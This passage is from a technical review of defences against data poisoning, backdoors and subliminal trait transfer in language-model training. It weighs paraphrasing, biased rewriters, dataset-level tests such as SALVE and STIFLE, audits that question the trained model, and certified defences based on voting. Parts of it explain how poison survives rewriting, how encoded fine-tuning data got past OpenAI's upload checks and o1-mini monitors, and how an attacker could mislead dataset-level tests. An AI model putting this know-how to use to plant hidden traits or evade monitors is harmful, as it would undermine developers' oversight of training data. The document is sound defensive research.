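Paraphrasing lowered the rate at which students named the target in 15 of the 16 cases, and the average fell by more than a third, from 55.7% to 35.9%. Draganov and colleagues call the effects of paraphrasing and the oracle judge "marginal reductions", which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing still failed as a defence, because the remaining rate was far above that of students trained on clean answers, who almost never named the target.

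The only increase, 16 percentage points for the UK with GPT-4.1 Mini, is probably noise, since the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 10 points. The team's broader measure, which also counts related countries, fell from 52% to 40% for the same student. Any answer that names the UK should count on both measures, so on the same answers the broader figure should be at least as high as the narrower one. It is 12 points lower, so the two figures must come from separate sets of answers, and the gap gives some idea of how much the results vary.

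Paraphrasing had the least effect on the UK data overall. Averaged over the four students, the rate fell from 42% to 37% for the UK, but from 36% to 16% for Stalin. Paraphrasing also failed to stop the version of the attack that uses a trigger.

### Rare tokens, wording and meaning

The two sets of experiments had more similar results than their descriptions suggest. Plain paraphrasing reduced average attack success by 45% in Halloran and Bhatt's backdoor tests and by 36% in the Phantom Transfer tests. In both cases, how much of an attack survives paraphrasing should depend on whether the attack relies on rare tokens, wording or meaning.

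A paraphraser tends to drop rare tokens because they contribute nothing to the meaning. The fuller results of the rephrasing test by Graf and colleagues show how much difference this makes:

| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger for harmful compliance | 6.7% |
| False or slanted opinion | 65.3% |
| Harmful content that accompanied the trigger | 70.0% |

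At a survival rate of 6.7%, 250 poisoned documents would leave about 17 with a working trigger. For 250 to survive, an attacker would have to get about 3,700 into the corpus. Rewriting makes this kind of backdoor harder to plant but doesn't rule it out. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* likewise found only partial protection for text classifiers, where a single planted token can determine the label.

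A trigger that means something is more likely to survive paraphrasing. One backdoor in Halloran and Bhatt's tests used a nonsense word, but another used a statement of the current year, which a careful paraphraser would have reason to keep. This may partly explain why the average success rate was still 41.0% after paraphrasing.

Plain paraphrasing is much less effective against poison whose harm lies in its meaning. Halloran and Bhatt also fine-tuned the models on 5,000 samples that included 100 harmful ones with no trigger. Averaged over the four models, compliance with harmful requests was 69% with no defence, 62% after plain paraphrasing, 60% after closed-book rewriting and 31% after open-book rewriting. Plain paraphrasing did not reduce compliance in the two Llama models. A faithful paraphrase of a harmful answer is still harmful, whereas the open-book rewriter had examples of harmless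 text to imitate and could change what the sample said.

That advantage disappears when the original is already harmless. In one sample from the UK dataset, the task was to name three things people often forget for a party. The teacher's answer was "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The paraphraser changed this to "Bags of ice. Trash bags. Extension cords." The new version removes the British term but lists the same three objects in the same order. The teacher chose these three from hundreds of possible items, and a paraphraser has to keep that choice, because replacing the extension cords with candles would change the meaning of the answer.

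Nobody knows whether these objects carry any of the preference for the UK. But suppose a biased teacher includes tea in 6% of its party lists and an unbiased one in 2%. A paraphraser might turn "tea" into "a pot of tea", which would leave both percentages unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that choices like this carry part of the trait. Jürß and Liò identified the targets of Phantom Transfer datasets with a sentence encoder, which mainly represents meaning, and a faithful paraphrase preserves that. Attack success falls after paraphrasing, which suggests that wording carries another part of the trait.

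Open-book rewriting appears to be untested on Phantom Transfer. The retrieved examples would be other harmless answers, so they would be unlikely to make the rewriter change the teacher's choice of content.

### Rewriting only the prompts

Rewriting only part of a sample can leave the poison in the rest. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teacher models with a favourite animal write step-by-step solutions to maths problems. They then replaced the formatting instruction in each prompt with one of 5,184 paraphrases. Students still acquired the preference in many of the set-ups, which is unsurprising because the teachers' solutions had not changed. The result is therefore only weak evidence against rewriting the solutions themselves.

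The same team had more success with a change to training. They added a penalty for departing from the original model, kept it at full strength for the first pass through the data, and then gradually removed it. Averaged over five models, this reduced the rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 to 0.85 percentage points, while reducing the gain in maths accuracy only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. This result may not apply to other training methods, since a stronger penalty of a similar kind had increased the transfer of traits in preference tuning.

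### How much information a rewrite can keep

Information theory limits what an honest rewriter can add. Let Z be the attacker's hidden choice, such as which country the teacher favours. Let X be the original dataset and Y the rewritten one. If the rewriter works only from X and from random choices unrelated to the attack, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; X)

The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so the inequality means that rewriting cannot make the dataset reveal more about the attacker's choice. But rewriting may not remove any information, because the two sides can be equal. For example, if the only clue were how often tea appeared in party lists, a paraphraser that kept every item would preserve all of the information.

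The rewritten dataset would carry no information about the attacker's choice only if it were equally probable whatever the attacker had chosen. For the party list, the rewriter would have to replace the teacher's three objects with others picked independently of them. In that case, the developer might as well discard the teacher's answers and have a trusted model answer the prompts.

Most rewriting falls between these extremes. Suppose it erases the signal from half of the samples and leaves the others unchanged. The first half then acts like clean data, and mixing in clean answers is known to weaken Phantom Transfer. This would produce a partial fall in attack success, like the one Draganov and colleagues measured.

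An attack could become stronger after rewriting without contradicting the inequality, which limits only how much information the text carries about the attacker. For example, a rewriter may turn a garbled planted comment into a clear sentence that a student model learns more easily, even though the sentence reveals nothing new about the attacker.

The limit also depends on the source of the rewriter's other material. If an attacker has poisoned the rewriter or the collection that supplies its benign examples, the rewritten text can contain information that was never in the original.

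### A rewriter with its own bias

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested what happens when the rewriter has a hidden preference. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A judge discarded every paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

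A student trained on paraphrases from a model biased towards dolphins named dolphins as its favourite 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on an unbiased model's paraphrases. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point increase for owls was not statistically significant.

In another test, the rewriter that loved dolphins paraphrased sentences describing them as ugly or vicious, and its student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. A second judge and a manual check found that the rewriter had softened or reversed the criticism in only 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases. Using original text with a clean meaning therefore does not protect against a biased rewriter, and checking that each paraphrase is faithful does not reveal the bias.

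Blank and colleagues obtained a similar result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A teacher model with a preference for tigers passed it on to a student model through its paraphrases of the Alpaca dataset, and a single steering vector accounted for the effect.

In both studies, the rewriter and the student were the same model. Gisler and colleagues did not test whether a preference passes between different models through such strictly faithful paraphrases. Their student also trained on prompts that included the original sentence, whereas a developer who rewrites a corpus would normally train only on the new version. Choosing a rewriter from a different model family than the student seems sensible, but it doesn't guarantee protection, because Phantom Transfer has crossed between families.

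The rewriter therefore needs as much scrutiny as a teacher model. Halloran and Bhatt used NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, a publicly shared model that its maker had modified to stop it refusing requests. There is no sign that it is compromised, but a developer who used it to rewrite every sample would be trusting its maker with the entire dataset.

### Rephrased pretraining data

Some developers already rewrite pretraining text to improve its quality. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using a single model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to rephrase web pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots with five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a rephrased dataset of 486 billion tokens.

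Rewriting every sample may remove many backdoors that rely on odd strings, but it could also multiply planted opinions. If developers rewrite every page with five prompts, and each version keeps the opinion as often as in Graf and colleagues' test, 100 planted documents would become about 330 poisoned ones, all worded differently. Developers who keep the original pages in the corpus would also have the 100 originals.

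No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a pretraining corpus, rephrases it and then trains a model on the result. Graf and colleagues came closest, but they counted the opinions that survived in rephrased text and trained their models on poison in its original words. Researchers could run the missing experiment using the same set-up and modest compute, since the models were small. It would need to include models trained on several rephrasings of each page, because repeating an opinion in different words might teach it more effectively than the original comment did.

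## Testing the whole dataset or the trained model

Filtering and rewriting both work on one sample at a time, so a trait can survive them when no single sample contains enough of it to notice. A defender can also test the whole dataset for a pattern that appears only across many samples, or train a model on the data and examine the model. These methods may detect that something is wrong, identify the trait, or remove it, but a method that does one may not do the others. Detection is enough to reject the dataset, but a defender must know what the trait is to check for it in models already trained on the data.

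### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose sevens make up 10% of the digits written by an unbiased teacher and 12% of those written by a teacher biased toward owls. A defender who knows both rates can score a text by its log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the biased teacher to its probability under the unbiased one. Each 7 adds 0.182 nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits) to the score, and every other digit subtracts 0.0225. On text by the biased teacher, the score rises by an average of 0.002 nats per digit, or about 0.01 for a list of five digits.

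When differences are this small, a list by the unbiased teacher lowers the score by about as much as a list by the biased teacher raises it. If the average change per list is D, the variance is about 2D. After n independent lists, the two possibilities are this many standard deviations apart:

separation = 2nD / √(2nD) = √(2nD)

With D = 0.01, the separation is 0.14 for one list and 14 for 10,000 lists. A filter that scored each list separately, with a 5% false-positive rate, would catch only 6.6% of the biased lists. A test of all 10,000 lists together, with a threshold halfway between the two averages, would in theory be wrong less than once in a trillion tests.

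These figures assume that the defender knows which alternative to test. Testing a million possible traits, while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, raises the threshold only to about 5.3 standard deviations, still far below 14. The difficulty is including the right trait among those tested and calculating how it would change the text.

The defender's mistakes about clean text also add up. If the unbiased teacher actually writes sevens 10.5% of the time, perhaps because someone changed its settings, the defender's score will drift a little with every sample. Over a large enough dataset, this harmless difference can look like strong evidence of a trait.

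### The limits of judging samples separately

Some attacks can't be detected by checking each sample separately. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) studied companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The attacker is a customer, and the company screens each sample the customer uploads. A model can usually word the same reply in several natural ways. If the attacker chooses the wording based on hidden information, the dataset can teach the model a code, even though every reply is harmless and one the original model would be likely to produce.

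For example, suppose a model begins its replies in four ways, each equally often. In a poisoned dataset, each opening is still equally common, but a hidden property of the question determines which one appears. A defender who doesn't know this rule learns nothing from one reply. With 1,000 replies, a table of openings against that property would clearly show that questions with the same property always get the same opening, but the defender would have to think of checking for this link.

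The attacks got past OpenAI's checks on uploaded data. They also got past stronger monitors that the team built with OpenAI's o1-mini, although those monitors caught earlier attacks that hid text in ciphers.

Draganov and colleagues gave an oracle judge the codebook, and it caught reconstructions of two of these attacks. But the clean samples in that test had a different format from the poisoned ones, so the judge could have separated the two groups by format alone. If the clean samples had used the same format with randomly chosen wording, about a quarter of them would have matched the code by chance, and a judge reading samples one at a time could not have told these from the poison.

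The argument applies to attacks that use natural variation in a model's output, and checking samples separately can still catch cruder poison. The argument also does not guarantee that testing samples together will succeed. Davies and colleagues describe how to scale up their attack to make detection across samples harder.

### Averaging over a dataset

The simplest way to test many samples together is to average a measurement over them, so that unrelated variation cancels out. Hadley and Gultepe tried this on number lists generated by teacher models that each favoured a particular animal. They ran 512 lists from each teacher through the original model, averaged its activations and gradients, and compared the averages with steering vectors for different animals.

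When the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, the average gradient tended to resemble the vector for the right animal, more clearly in Gemma 2B than in Llama 3.1 8B. The average activations revealed nothing, and neither measurement worked when the preference came from a system prompt. Hadley and Gultepe say they would probably not have identified the animals without already having the right vectors, which a real defender would not have.

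Jürß and Liò's averaged sentence representations worked better on Phantom Transfer's prose than on lists of digits. Prose can carry faint associations with the target that digits lack.

### Searching for the prompt behind a dataset

A defender with no list of suspected traits has to search for the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces a method for this, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which searches for the system prompt that makes the dataset most probable. SALVE assumes that the teacher wrote its answers under a prompt such as "You love cats."

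If the teacher's real prompt was s*, the average loss for a candidate prompt s is:

L(s) = H + KL(P(answer | question, s*) ‖ P(answer | question, s))

H is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which measures how unpredictable they are and is the same for every candidate. The second term measures how far the candidate's answer probabilities are from the teacher's, averaged over questions. It is never negative and is zero only if the two prompts give identical probabilities, so the true prompt has the lowest possible loss. The researchers also extend an earlier theorem to show that two different prompts almost never give identical probabilities, so another prompt would almost never tie with the true one.

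The proof assumes unlimited data, a defender who has the same model as the teacher, and answers sampled from the model's full distribution without filtering. Real datasets are finite, and experimenters usually discard lists in the wrong format. The proof also doesn't show how to find the prompt or how much worse the next-best one is. A version with one word replaced by a synonym could fit almost as well, though finding that version would be good enough for a defender.

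SALVE approximates the search in four steps:

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and train them to lower the loss on the dataset while the model's weights stay fixed. These vectors, called a soft prompt, don't have to correspond to any words.
2. With the vectors in place, ask the model to repeat its system prompt, so that it puts them into words.
3. Build a written prompt one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, sample 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best prompts so far, and keep the four of these 64 candidates with the lowest loss on 256 training samples.
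4. Return the prompt with the lowest loss from any round.

The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10,000 number lists for each of four animals. Over five runs per animal, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One prompt recovered from the cat data describes an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The recovered prompts had an average loss of 0.437, about three quarters of the way from the loss with Qwen's default prompt to the loss with the real prompts. Each run took about an hour and a half on one A100 GPU.

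Seven other text-search methods never produced the animal's name in 20 runs each. One of them lowered the loss to 0.452 with strings of gibberish, which shows the defender that the data differs from the model's normal output but not how. Most of SALVE's success seems to come from asking the model to put a soft prompt into words, because a simpler version that sampled complete prompts and kept the best also produced the animal's name 18 times.

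### SALVE on other models and mixed data

SALVE also reliably recovered the animal from data generated by OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Students trained on the Llama models' lists barely acquired the preference, so a positive result doesn't mean that ordinary training on the data would change a model. It is still a reason for caution, because the Llama students did acquire the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors.

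To test mixed data, the team replaced varying shares of the 10,000 lists with random numbers or lists from an unbiased teacher. SALVE needed about the same share of original lists to identify the animal as students needed to start preferring it. At that share, a developer could also find the preference by training a student and questioning it, but only if they thought to ask about animals.

The method works much less well when the teacher's preference doesn't come from a prompt. With steered teachers, only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, the search found such a prompt but returned a different one with a lower loss. A defender could read all the candidates instead of only the returned prompt, but would then have to identify the right animal from hundreds of prompts.

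SALVE can also search for the prompt behind a set of preference pairs. One test used pairs chosen with Logit-Linear Selection to promote sycophancy, and three runs on each of five models produced 15 prompts. A language model read each prompt and made five guesses about how the data would change a model, and a second model checked the guesses. For 10 of the 15 prompts, including at least one from every model, this process identified sycophancy in more than half of its repetitions. It almost never identified sycophancy from prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs.

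The failures could mislead a defender. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data called for "mean" replies, nearly the opposite of the trait. Another correctly specified only compliments but added a judgmental attitude about carbs. A defender would need to run the search several times and check the results, for example by setting aside part of the dataset beforehand and measuring how much each recovered prompt improves the fit on that part.

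A better fit would still not prove that the prompt describes something harmful. The researchers note that one prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effects. In the Phantom Transfer datasets, that effect is probably brevity, so SALVE might return an instruction to be concise that doesn't mention Catholicism. A defender could try to prevent this by including a request for short answers in every candidate prompt, so that the search would favor prompts that capture the remaining effects.

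### Finding the most consistent weight change

Egan and colleagues make no assumption about a system prompt, but their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks. The defender fine-tunes a fresh copy of one base model on each dataset and records how its weights change. The teacher has the same trait in every task, so the trait should affect all the copies in much the same way, while useful skills should vary more from task to task.

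Let Δⱼ be the weight change from dataset j, and Δ̄ the average change over all m datasets. The scatter matrix S measures how much the changes vary in each direction, and the estimate of the trait is the direction û:

S = (1/m) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Suppose the weights can change in only two directions, one for the trait and one for a skill, and the defender has four datasets.

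| Dataset | Change along the trait direction | Change along the skill direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |

The average change is (1, 4), which points mostly towards the skill. The two columns are uncorrelated, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its column's variance. This gives (100, 1), which points almost exactly towards the trait.

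Egan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error, which is the share of û's squared length that points away from the trait. They define a direction's inconsistency as its variance divided by the square of its average. In this example, the inconsistency is 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for the skill. The error is at most the square of the ratio of the trait's inconsistency to the skill's, plus a small term for violations of the assumptions. Here the limit is 0.16%, and the actual error is 0.01%.

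The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The trait changes the weights in the same direction for every dataset, and more consistently than any shared skill does.
- The strength of the trait is uncorrelated with the strength of the skills across datasets.
- The parts of the changes that are specific to one task cancel out when averaged.
- The skills contribute at least as much as the trait to the average change.

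The number of datasets also limits the method. With nine datasets, the theory allows at most seven independent directions of shared skill, which is very few for a language model.

The estimate always gives some direction, even if there is no trait. It could also pick out a harmless habit that the teacher shows on every task. For instance, if all the datasets contained very short answers, brevity would satisfy the assumptions just as a hidden preference would, and û might combine the two.

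### Removing the trait from a trained model

Once the defender has û, they can subtract some or all of the weight change along it. Egan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names, maths problems and news summaries. They used nine animal preferences, all from system prompts. For each student, they calculated û from the other nine tasks, without using the student's own dataset.

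They report that removing part or all of the change along û suppressed the preference on every task without harming performance. They show this in curves and do not give an average reduction. They also had no suitable performance measure for the coding task.

The right amount to remove varied, and choosing it requires a test for the trait, so the defender has to identify the trait first. Egan and colleagues suggest identifying it by exaggerating the edit and reading the model's answers. When they subtracted about five to eight times the original change along û, the model mentioned the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. At larger multiples, it wrote nonsense.

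This behaviour is useful, but subtracting between one and five times the original change brought back the preference for the animal and sharply reduced task performance. A defender who removed too much could therefore restore the trait. This doesn't fit a simple picture of the trait as one direction in the weights, because subtracting more than the whole change should then push the model away from the animal.

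Egan and colleagues' method can miss a trait that transfers unevenly between datasets. They argue that such a trait is also less dangerous, because the student won't show it reliably. That is reasonable for a general preference but not for a backdoor, which can do serious harm even though it affects behaviour only when the trigger is present. They leave cue-dependent traits to future work.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

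STIFLE requires several datasets, but a developer with only one can still compare the model before and after fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts from a pretraining corpus. They recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each position.

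To interpret the average difference, they used standard tools to convert it into a list of related words. They also added an enlarged version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. For a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number lists, the top ten tokens in the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the enlarged difference and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

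The team then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both versions of the model. Compared with agents that could only question the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details. The study's 33 fine-tuned models included 20 trained on false facts and six trained on harmful advice. Only one had acquired its trait through subliminal learning, so the study provides little evidence about hidden traits.

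Hadley and Gultepe's results suggest that the method may not always work on such traits. They also looked for the words closest to the average change in a student's activations, which they measured on number lists in Gemma and Llama students. Most of the top words named the animal when the teacher had a steering vector, but when it had a system prompt, none of the top words in their four published examples did. The difference in either models or texts between the two teams could explain the disagreement.

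Minder and colleagues found that adding pretraining text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although in some cases the model learned the intended behaviour less well. They attribute the trace to overfitting on data whose samples all share one theme, so a trait from a small part of a large and varied dataset would probably be harder to read than those in their examples.

### Questioning the trained model

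Asking the model about itself is the audit that takes the least work. Draganov and colleagues asked models trained on their pro-Reagan data about their favourite thing, their loyalties, and what they should or shouldn't mention. A judge based on GPT-5 then decided from the answers whether something was wrong. The team did the same for the triggered version of the attack, in which a mention of Reagan makes the model favour Catholicism. The table shows how often the judge found a problem and, for the version without a trigger, how often its explanation mentioned Reagan.

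| Model | No trigger: problem found | No trigger: Reagan mentioned | Triggered version: problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 30% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 0% | 10% |

Direct questions were therefore good at detecting the plain attack but poor at identifying its target. The false-alarm rate of 30% is high for a single audit. If one in 100 models were poisoned, only about 3% of flagged models would actually be poisoned. Repeating the audit would help, as adding samples does. If the repetitions were independent, an unpoisoned model would have less than one chance in 100,000 of being flagged in ten audits in a row.

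The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an unpoisoned Gemma-3 was the control for all four students. Some of the gap for the other three could come from differences between the models. The questions about favourites and loyalties also suit an attack that plants a preference for a person.

For the triggered version, the judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism and never identified a backdoor from the answers to direct questions. The questions didn't contain the trigger, so most of the models were unlikely to answer oddly. Gemma-3 was the exception, but the judge detected only that something was wrong.

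The team also tried starting the model's answer for it, with openings such as "My loyalty is to". The auditor must be able to write part of the reply, so the team could test only Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 this way. The judge found a problem in 60% and 100% of audits for the plain attack, compared with 40% for the control. For the triggered version, the rates were 50% and 10%.

More elaborate questioning with the audit system Petri did worse. In Petri, one language model holds long conversations with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. With the default instructions, models trained with the plain attack scored 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for behaviour that needs attention, and the control scored 6.4. When Petri was instructed to look for favouritism, the scores were 4.0 to 6.4, compared with 4.5 for the control. These scores would have given a developer no clear reason to reject any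 of the models except perhaps OLMo-2.

### Rare poison and attackers who expect the test

Few of these methods have faced the conditions in which a defender would most need them. The table shows what the studies tested.

| Method | Phantom Transfer data | Poison mixed with clean data | Attacker who anticipates the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged sentence representations | Yes | No | No |
| SALVE | No | Yes, with number lists | No |
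| STIFLE | No | No | No |
| Activation comparison | No | Pretraining text added to narrow fine-tuning data | No |
| Questioning the model | Yes | Only in the triggered version, which was half clean | No |

Draganov and colleagues recommend comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, but did not try it on their own models. They have released the poisoned datasets, so other researchers could run both that comparison and SALVE on them with modest resources.

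An attacker who expects a joint test could add a prominent but harmless habit, which SALVE, STIFLE and activation comparisons might pick up instead of the trait. Phantom Transfer's short answers may already have this effect, although Draganov and colleagues chose them for other reasons. The attacker could also dilute the poison to weaken the signal, but this would weaken the trait too, making it a worse option than adding a habit.

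If only k of n samples come from the biased teacher, the separation between the two possibilities falls to about:

k√(2D) / √n

With D = 0.01 and 10,000 samples, a poisoned share of 40% gives a separation of 5.7 standard deviations, while a share of 10% gives only 1.4. For 250 poisoned documents in a million, the separation is 0.04 standard deviations. Joint tests therefore work best when a teacher wrote much of the dataset, which is also when Phantom Transfer works. They would be nearly useless against a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents, unless each document carried much stronger evidence than assumed here.

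Knowing who wrote each sample can recover some of the lost signal. If the 10% came from one supplier, the defender could test those 1,000 samples separately. The separation would rise from 1.4 to 4.5 standard deviations, because clean samples from other suppliers would no longer add noise.

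## Records of origin and guarantees that need no detection

A developer needs a record of where each sample came from to test one supplier's samples separately. With the same record, the developer can exclude a supplier it distrusts, or limit that supplier's share of the data, without finding any poison. In other defences, the developer trains several models on different parts of the data and keeps only the behaviour that enough of them share. All these methods work best when the poison comes from only a few sources, but one poisoned model can write text for many sources.

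### What a record should contain

A useful record of a model-written answer includes the model's exact version, its system prompt, the question and the question's source. For rewritten text, the record also includes the original and identifies the rewriter. If a model only selected the samples, the developer should keep the rejected ones too, because any bias from the model would be in which samples it chose. The record should also list each teacher's base model, since the animal preferences that Cloud and colleagues studied transfer most readily between models with the same base.

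Public datasets rarely come with this much information. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), developers build most new open datasets by reworking earlier ones or distilling stronger models. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), which compares what developers disclose about their instruction data, notes that an undisclosed teacher model answered some of the training prompts for Google's 2024 Gemma models. Anyone who trains another model on Gemma's answers therefore can't trace the data back to that earlier teacher.

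In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct missing records from public documentation. They had language models read each dataset's description, papers and blog posts, list the datasets it came from, and then do the same for those datasets. Starting from 83 popular datasets, they found 430 datasets with 971 links between them.

Li and colleagues used the links between datasets to explain how test questions had got into training data. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark Omni-Math because its makers had reused earlier datasets that included them. Poison could spread in the same way, and a record of each dataset's sources would still link the datasets after a model had reworded every sample. But Li and colleagues cannot recover a source that a dataset's makers forgot to mention or chose to hide.

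### When the teacher was poisoned unknowingly

Suppose a reputable company trains a teacher model on web text that includes the planted Citroen comments, fails to notice them, and sells 100,000 of the teacher's answers. The record correctly names the company, the model and the prompts, but gives the buyer no reason for concern because it omits what the teacher was trained on. A fuller record would also cover the teacher's training data, the models that wrote parts of it, and so on back to web pages by unknown authors.

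The record becomes much more useful once someone discovers the problem, because the buyer can then remove every answer by that teacher, including those no filter would flag. The buyer can also identify which of its models trained on those answers and need checking or retraining.

Before any such discovery, a developer can limit how much of the data comes from each teacher. A limit of 10% should dilute a trait like those in Phantom Transfer. It would do less against a backdoor, because 10% of a million samples is 100,000, far more than a backdoor may need. The limit also fails if two suppliers rely on the same poisoned source. Li and colleagues found that one dataset, Fast-Math-R1-SFT, combined a collection with a larger one that already contained it.

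### Detecting text written by models

If there are no records, a developer can try to infer which text came from a model. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, do this for a whole collection of documents, or for batches of it, using three measurements:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly word sequences become rarer from the most common to the least common
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is

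They expect model-written text to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare sequences and less disagreement. SynthSentry averages each measurement over the documents, leaving out the extremes, and compares the results with human text from before generative models were common. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f contains the three measurements, μ contains their averages in the human text, and Σ describes how they vary together. If the measurements were uncorrelated and lay 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their averages, the score would be √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

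The team tested SynthSentry on text from four generators with 70 to 135 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. For each test, they removed any model related to the generator from the three that score the text. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. Each test compared only 12 generated documents with 12 clean ones, and repeating a test could change the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.15. These results provide little evidence of how well SynthSentry would work on text from a current frontier model.

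The false-positive rate depended heavily on which documents the team used to set the threshold. With a target of 5%, a threshold based on the 15 documents used to fit the score wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents. A threshold based on 100 separate documents brought the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six subject areas. However, most of the test documents came from templates, and real ones vary more.

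Even an accurate detector of model-written text would not identify which documents are poisoned. Suppose models wrote 300,000 of a million documents, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the human-written ones, or 275,000 in total. If 250 of the model-written documents contain poison, it catches about 200 of them, or one in every 1,375 documents flagged. If people wrote the 250 poisoned documents, it catches only 12 or 13. When one teacher model has written the whole dataset, the detector can only confirm that a model wrote it, which the developer already knows.

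Myakala and colleagues do not present SynthSentry as a security tool. They assume that nobody is trying to evade it, and they note that an attacker who knew its three measurements could keep them normal.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Certified defences give a mathematical guarantee that a limited amount of poison cannot change a particular output. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one for classifiers:

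1. Assign each training sample to one of k parts with a hash function, which calculates a number from the sample's content.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. For each new input, have every classifier vote and return the label with the most votes.

A sample's part depends only on its own content, so adding or removing one sample changes one part and at most one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is guaranteed to stay the same after this many additions or removals:

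r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The value of t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose there are 50 parts and the vote is 35 to 15. An attacker who controls nine parts can at worst change the vote to 26 to 24, which leaves the result the same however much poison those parts contain. With ten parts, the attacker can force a tie at 25 each, and the result then depends on the rule for ties. A closer vote offers less protection. For example, a vote of 27 to 23 withstands only one corrupted part if ties go to the runner-up.

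For at least half of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the guarantee covered more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, it covered only nine. Splitting the training data into more parts can increase the number of votes an attacker has to change, but it leaves each classifier with less data to learn from.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, voting among classifiers trained on different parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023)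 compared defences for text classifiers and found that a variant of this voting method worked best, ahead of paraphrasing.

The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned sample can compromise a whole part, which is very pessimistic. If an attacker plants 250 documents and a hash function divides the data into 50 parts, each part gets about five of them. Nearly every part then contains poison, so the guarantee no longer applies. But splitting the data might still work, because even 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a reliable backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

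### Voting on generated text

Guarantees against poisoning are harder to give for language models because each token a model writes affects all the later ones. Many changes of wording are harmless, so *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output.

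Suppose 50 models vote on the next token, with 30 votes for A, 15 for B and 5 for a harmful token. Changing eight votes from A to B makes B win by 23 to 22, so the stability guarantee holds with up to seven corrupted parts. Making the harmful token win takes 13 changed votes, so the validity guarantee holds with up to 12. Validity tolerates more corrupted parts, but the defender has to specify which output to rule out.

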